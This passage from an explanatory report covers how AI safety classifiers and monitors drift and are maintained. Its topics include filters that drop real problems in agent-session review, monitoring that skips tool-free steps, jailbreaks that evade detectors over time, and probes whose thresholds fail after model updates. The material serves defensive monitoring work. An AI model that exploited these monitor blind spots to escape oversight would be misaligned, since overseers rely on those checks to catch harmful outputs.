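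People review about 50 of these agent sessions a week, chosen by an automated filter that cuts false positives by a factor of about 185. In two of Anthropic's tests, the filter also removed most of the real problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that this would matter little if the filter dropped problems at random, but would be serious if it always dropped the same kind. He also objects that the monitoring skips any step in which the model uses no tools, and recommends giving every output a small chance of being checked at random. Such checks would restore the overlap that statistical corrections need.

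### Labels from outside the loop

Labels are more useful for breaking the loop if the old classifier didn't influence them. An operator who hides the score from some reviewers can also measure how much the others defer to it. If reviewers uphold 28% of the outputs in a given score range when they see the score and 10% when they don't, with 500 decisions in each group, the gap is far too large to be chance. The main drawback is the extra reviews.

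Operators can also get examples from people who are trying to beat the classifier. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a passage from Anthropic's safety policy that says the company updates its classifiers with data from monitoring, incident response, rewards for reported jailbreaks and red-teaming. When a tester reports a jailbreak, a violation that the classifier missed gets a label. Anthropic moved further from the feedback loop with the retrained biology classifier for Fable 5, because it developed the training data from written rules instead of past review decisions. But both methods are limited to the attacks and violations that testers and rule-writers think of. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says that the company also updates its classifiers based on how people use its models, and random audits are one way to learn about uses that nobody expected.

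Audits also intrude on privacy, because reviewers read conversations that nothing has marked as suspicious, almost all of them from people who have done nothing wrong. Terms of service can also limit which labels engineers may train on. For Claude users who opt out of model training, the privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas allows training only on conversations that the existing system has already flagged and the few that users report. A random audit could still measure what the classifier misses among users who have not opted out, but those who opt out may use the service differently.

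### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

The duty applies to the system's provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells or uses it under its own name. Like Article 14, it does not generally apply to ordinary chat moderation, including the retraining of safety classifiers on review decisions. It would cover a recruitment tool that keeps learning from the people an employer chose to hire, which is a clear case of selective labels. Whether the duty covers a tool that engineers retrain separately and release as a new version every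 few months is less certain, because the article does not define "continue to learn".

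## How classifiers and thresholds go out of date

An unchanged classifier can drift, or become less accurate, when the traffic, the policy or the model it monitors changes.

### Five causes of drift

The first cause is a change in who uses a service or how they use it. A chat service that opens in a new country receives languages and topics that were rare in its training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a small guard model for Russian and English that does best on its developers' own Russian tests and worse on English moderation benchmarks. Existing users can also change their habits. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short requests for help with cyberattacks did poorly on long inputs, so such a probe would lose accuracy as users began pasting in whole code repositories. Training on long inputs cost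 more than ten times as much, so the researchers instead redesigned the probe to pick out the highest-scoring tokens, which kept long harmless text from diluting the effect of a short harmful passage on the score.

Gaining or losing a single customer can also change how common violations are. For example, one business was behind the 100,000 child abuse violations that Anthropic found.

When operators rewrite a policy, the correct answer for the same text changes. After Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, blocking requests to do so became a mistake. Even a classifier that reads the policy each time may not adapt at once. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges in five languages and found that they mostly applied their built-in definition of unsafe, even when the instructions gave a different one.

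A fourth cause is a new version of the monitored model, which may write in a different style and represent the same text with different activations.

Finally, people adapt to the filter. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of real jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

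### When violations become rarer

A change in prevalence is the easiest kind of drift to calculate. If violations at the invented service fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000, precision falls from 8% to 2% by the earlier formula, although the classifier has not changed. It now flags 225 violations a day and still flags about 10,000 harmless outputs.

Calibrated scores become too high for the same reason. If only the prevalence has changed, operators can correct them in the same way as a newly trained classifier's scores, here written with odds instead of logits:

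new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

Here the last term is about one quarter, so a calibrated score of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) becomes 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4). *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier needs this correction.

With the earlier costs and reviewer errors, the correction changes the cheapest decision for two of the four score ranges:

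| Original score | Violations at 1 in 1,000 | Cheapest decision | Violations at 1 in 4,000 | Cheapest decision |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.01% | Release | 0.003% | Release |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.5% | Review | 0.4% | Release |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 10% | Review | 2.7% | Review |
| Above 0.9 | 50% | Refuse | 20% | Review |

The service would now need about 3,400 reviews a day instead of 9,890. If the operators changed nothing, it would refuse 500 harmless outputs a day to stop 125 violations. They can correct the scores and keep the calibrated thresholds of 0.014 and 0.25, or get the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and raising the thresholds to 0.054 and 0.57.

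The correction requires an estimate of the new prevalence, which operators can get without labels. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) describes one method, whose simplest form works backwards from the share of outputs the classifier flags:

new prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

This works badly when violations are rare, because nearly all flags are false alarms. If the false-positive rate had meanwhile risen from 1% to 1.05%, the formula would give a prevalence of about 1 in 1,200 instead of 1 in 4,000.

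Another method starts with the old prevalence, corrects every score for it, takes the average as a new estimate of prevalence and repeats until the estimate settles. It needs no retraining but assumes calibrated scores, according to Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the estimates became less accurate as calibration worsened, but stayed much closer to the true prevalence than the old figure was. The correction multiplies each score's odds, so it can't change a score of exactly 0 and is of little use for guard models that score almost everything 0 or 1.

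The correction also fails if the remaining violations are of a different kind. Suppose the 750 violations that disappeared came from careless users, and the other 250 come from people who disguise their requests. If the classifier catches only 40% of the disguised requests, precision falls to 1%, and many violations get low scores, which the correction would lower further.

### When the monitored model changes

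A probe is especially vulnerable to model updates because it reads the model's activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on public models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same probes and thresholds on updated versions of the models. In 10 of 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which at the invented service would mean about 150,000 false flags a day. Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect, cutting the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged from 74% to 37%.

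The probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before. Ranking is usually measured by the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, and this changed by less than 0.006 in every test. An update that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking intact but pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold. A team that checked only ranking after an update would have missed all 11 failures.

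Eight of the failures came from the first half of the study, which mostly compared a raw model with its first chat version, a change that a running chat service would not normally make. In the second half, which covered updates between chat models and later training steps, the threshold failed in three of nine tests. The two halves also differed in how the probes read the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

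Fine-tuning can damage the ranking too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested four kinds of safety probe on two models. Fine-tuning lowered the ranking measure by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, while quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1% to 3%. Duan repaired the probes without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and learning to convert the new activations into the old kind. By the ranking measure, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. When Shire and Kim tried similar conversions, the false-positive rate often stayed far from its target, so a repaired probe still needs a new threshold.

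In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a simulated change in a model's internal representation of text reduced a toxicity classifier to guessing. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so a team watching confidence could have missed the collapse. But the simulation added random noise instead of using a real update, and the change was substantial. By the paper's own formula, noise of 0.02 in each of about 900 dimensions adds up to around 60% of the length of the original representation. The real updates in the other two studies did less damage.

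The accuracy of text-only classifiers also depends on which model wrote the text. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of replies raised one judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to harmful requests, many of them jailbreaks. When the requests were not jailbreaks, one judge was right on 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of replies from a larger Gemma model. The researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already called harmful. This left out refusals that are easy to classify, so accuracy on ordinary traffic should be higher.

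None of these studies tracks a company's own classifier across successive releases of its main model. They show that such a loss can happen and is sometimes large, but not how often it happens in commercial services.

### Detecting drift before the labels arrive

Reviewers' labels may arrive days late, and most released outputs never get one. Operators therefore also watch signals that need few labels or none.

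One such signal is the distribution of scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a classifier's most recent scores with a stored set from normal traffic. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of the old scores but only 60% of the new ones are below 0.2, the gap at that point is 30 percentage points. The monitor correctly raised an alarm in 86.8% of tests, on average about 40 items after the change.

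But these tests replaced harmless text with mostly harmful text, a far larger change than most services will experience. At the invented service, a window of 100 outputs contains about one flagged output, which is too few to detect a fall in violations from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. Scores can also change without a loss of accuracy. An influx of students asking about chemistry could set off the alarm even if the classifier judged every question correctly.

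An overall average can also hide a small but serious change. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks several signals separately, including attacks on identity groups and the classifier's uncertainty. In live use, its measure of missed violations would still depend on late reviews or on indirect signs, such as disagreement between models.

Operators can also watch the flag rate and the overturn rate, which is the share of flags that reviewers dismiss. A rising overturn rate shows that precision has fallen, but not why. Two very different changes at the invented service would look almost the same:

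| | Less abuse | More misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations a day | 250 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 22.5% |
| Flags a day | 10,223 | 10,215 |
| Overturn rate | 98% | 98% |
| Violations released a day | 25 | 775 |

In both cases the operators see slightly fewer flags and more dismissals, and they might conclude that abuse is declining. A random audit of 10,000 released outputs would distinguish the cases, because it would find about eight violations on average in the second and usually none in the first. An audit of 300 would probably find none in either. Small audits work better on flagged outputs. If operators reviewed 300 outputs scored above 0.9, they could easily see that the share of violations had fallen from 50% to 20%.

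A fixed test set cannot reveal changes in traffic, because an unchanged text classifier gives the same answers to the same texts. It is useful when something inside the system changes. After a model update, for example, operators can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many a probe flags. Shire and Kim estimated this rate from the average and spread of the probe's scores. In tests at many model layers, the estimate detected 92% of the damaging updates and cleared 90% of the others, while a check based on ranking detected 2% of the damaging updates.

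Operators also need to test a text classifier on replies written by the new model, since a test set of old replies won't reveal any problem the classifier has with the new model's style. Old test sets can even discourage an upgrade. In *ExpGuard* (2026), training a guard model on replies from a newer, stronger model improved its results on specialist topics, but the researchers kept the older model's replies, partly because many public benchmarks contain text from older or smaller models.

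### Regime-Conditional Verification

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) describes a method meant to detect drift and repair it without retraining the classifier. The method trains two small probes on the classifier's internal state. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. Two probes work better than one because missing a violation is a different mistake from blocking something harmless. When a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

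The probes learn from examples labelled under the operator's own policy. This can work because a classifier built from a general language model still represents many features of a text that it stopped using after safety training. In tests on three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. Agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset. But the policy labels came from another language model. When the researchers used people's labels instead, agreement rose in four combinations and fell in two.

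They also added a rule that two of the classifiers had not been trained on, which counts agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation even if the assistant's reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, these two classifiers' recall was initially about 12 percentage points lower on the new rule than on familiar rules. With the probes, the gap shrank to less than 2 points. On the other dataset, recall also rose, but a larger gap remained.

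To test maintenance, the researchers gradually mixed a new category of harm into recorded traffic checked by Llama Guard 3. They ran 100 such episodes, with ten categories and ten random variations of each:

1. The system counts how often the probes doubt a verdict, and raises an alarm when doubts stay above their normal rate.
2. The operator labels 300 recent items and refits the probes on them.
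3. The operator tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items. They pass if recall is at most 5 percentage points below its level before the drift and the share of harmless items blocked is at most 5 points above.
4. If they fail, the operator labels 300 more items and tries again, up to four times in all. After that, the classifier itself needs retraining.

The probes passed in 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including those for the test. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, the probes passed in 87 episodes.

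A repair could pass even if the new probes were no better than the old ones. Recall rose in only 44 of the 79 repairs. In the other 35, the old probes already met the recall standard on the same test items. The test was also imprecise, with a standard error of 3 to 7 points on recall, about as large as the permitted loss.

The bigger obstacle for a chat service is that violations are rare. The monitor typically raised its alarm when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic, but the 400 new violations a day in the earlier example make up only 0.04% of the invented service's traffic. A random sample of 300 outputs would usually contain no violations. A service would have to apply the method to outputs with a much higher share of violations, such as flagged ones, and would then learn nothing about the outputs the classifier releases.

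The monitor was also not clearly better than comparing score distributions. Both methods detected every episode. The monitor did so slightly earlier but raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without drift, while the comparison raised none. In a separate test that introduced new categories one after another, two of five runs ended with a category that set off no alarm, because the monitor had come to treat earlier attacks as normal traffic.

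The drift was artificial, and the conversations were single exchanges in English. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal state, so a company can use it on a classifier it runs itself but not on one that gives it only scores.

### Whether to move the threshold or retrain

Operators can respond to drift in four main ways. The speeds below are rough estimates:

| Response | Speed | New labels | What it can fix | Main risk |
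|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | Minutes | None | A fault in the latest release | The old version's weaknesses return |
| Move the threshold | Hours | None to a few hundred | Too many or too few flags | Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other |
| Recalibrate | Hours to days | Hundreds | Scores that no longer match frequencies | The labels may not represent current traffic |
| Retrain | Days to weeks | Hundreds to many thousands | Poor ranking, new violations, new rules | New mistakes elsewhere |

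The choice between retraining the classifier and recalculating its threshold depends mainly on whether the classifier still ranks violations above harmless items. If it does, retraining is usually unnecessary. Shire and Kim recalculated their thresholds on 1,000 harmless prompts, without new labels, and brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests from the first half of their study. The prompts have to be harmless because, with a 1% target, about the ten highest-scoring prompts determine the threshold, and a few violations mislabelled as harmless could raise it far too much.

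If a classifier no longer scores harmful outputs higher than harmless ones, changing the threshold won't help. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's ranking of replies from Llama-3.1-8B was between slightly worse and modestly better than chance, depending on the attack. Lowering the threshold would have caught more harmful replies, but it would also have flagged harmless ones at nearly the same rate.

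Retraining is the better response to new kinds of violation, but the results depend on the choice of examples. Xin and colleagues updated a toxicity classifier with likely misses, likely false alarms and uncertain cases instead of a random sample, and recall on a dataset of difficult hate speech rose from 71% to 85%. Finding the misses required correct labels, which a live service would first have to collect.

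Retraining can work without new human labels. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week on its own verdicts, which cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This did as well as having people label everything. It worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually enough for the detector to recognise each new version. The method failed on entirely new attacks, and the study assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

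Rolling back helps only if the operator's own change caused the problem. If a new model has shifted a probe's scores, restoring the old probe does nothing, because the probe has not changed. The operator has to restore the old model or reset the threshold. If attackers have found a new technique, an older classifier will probably miss it too.
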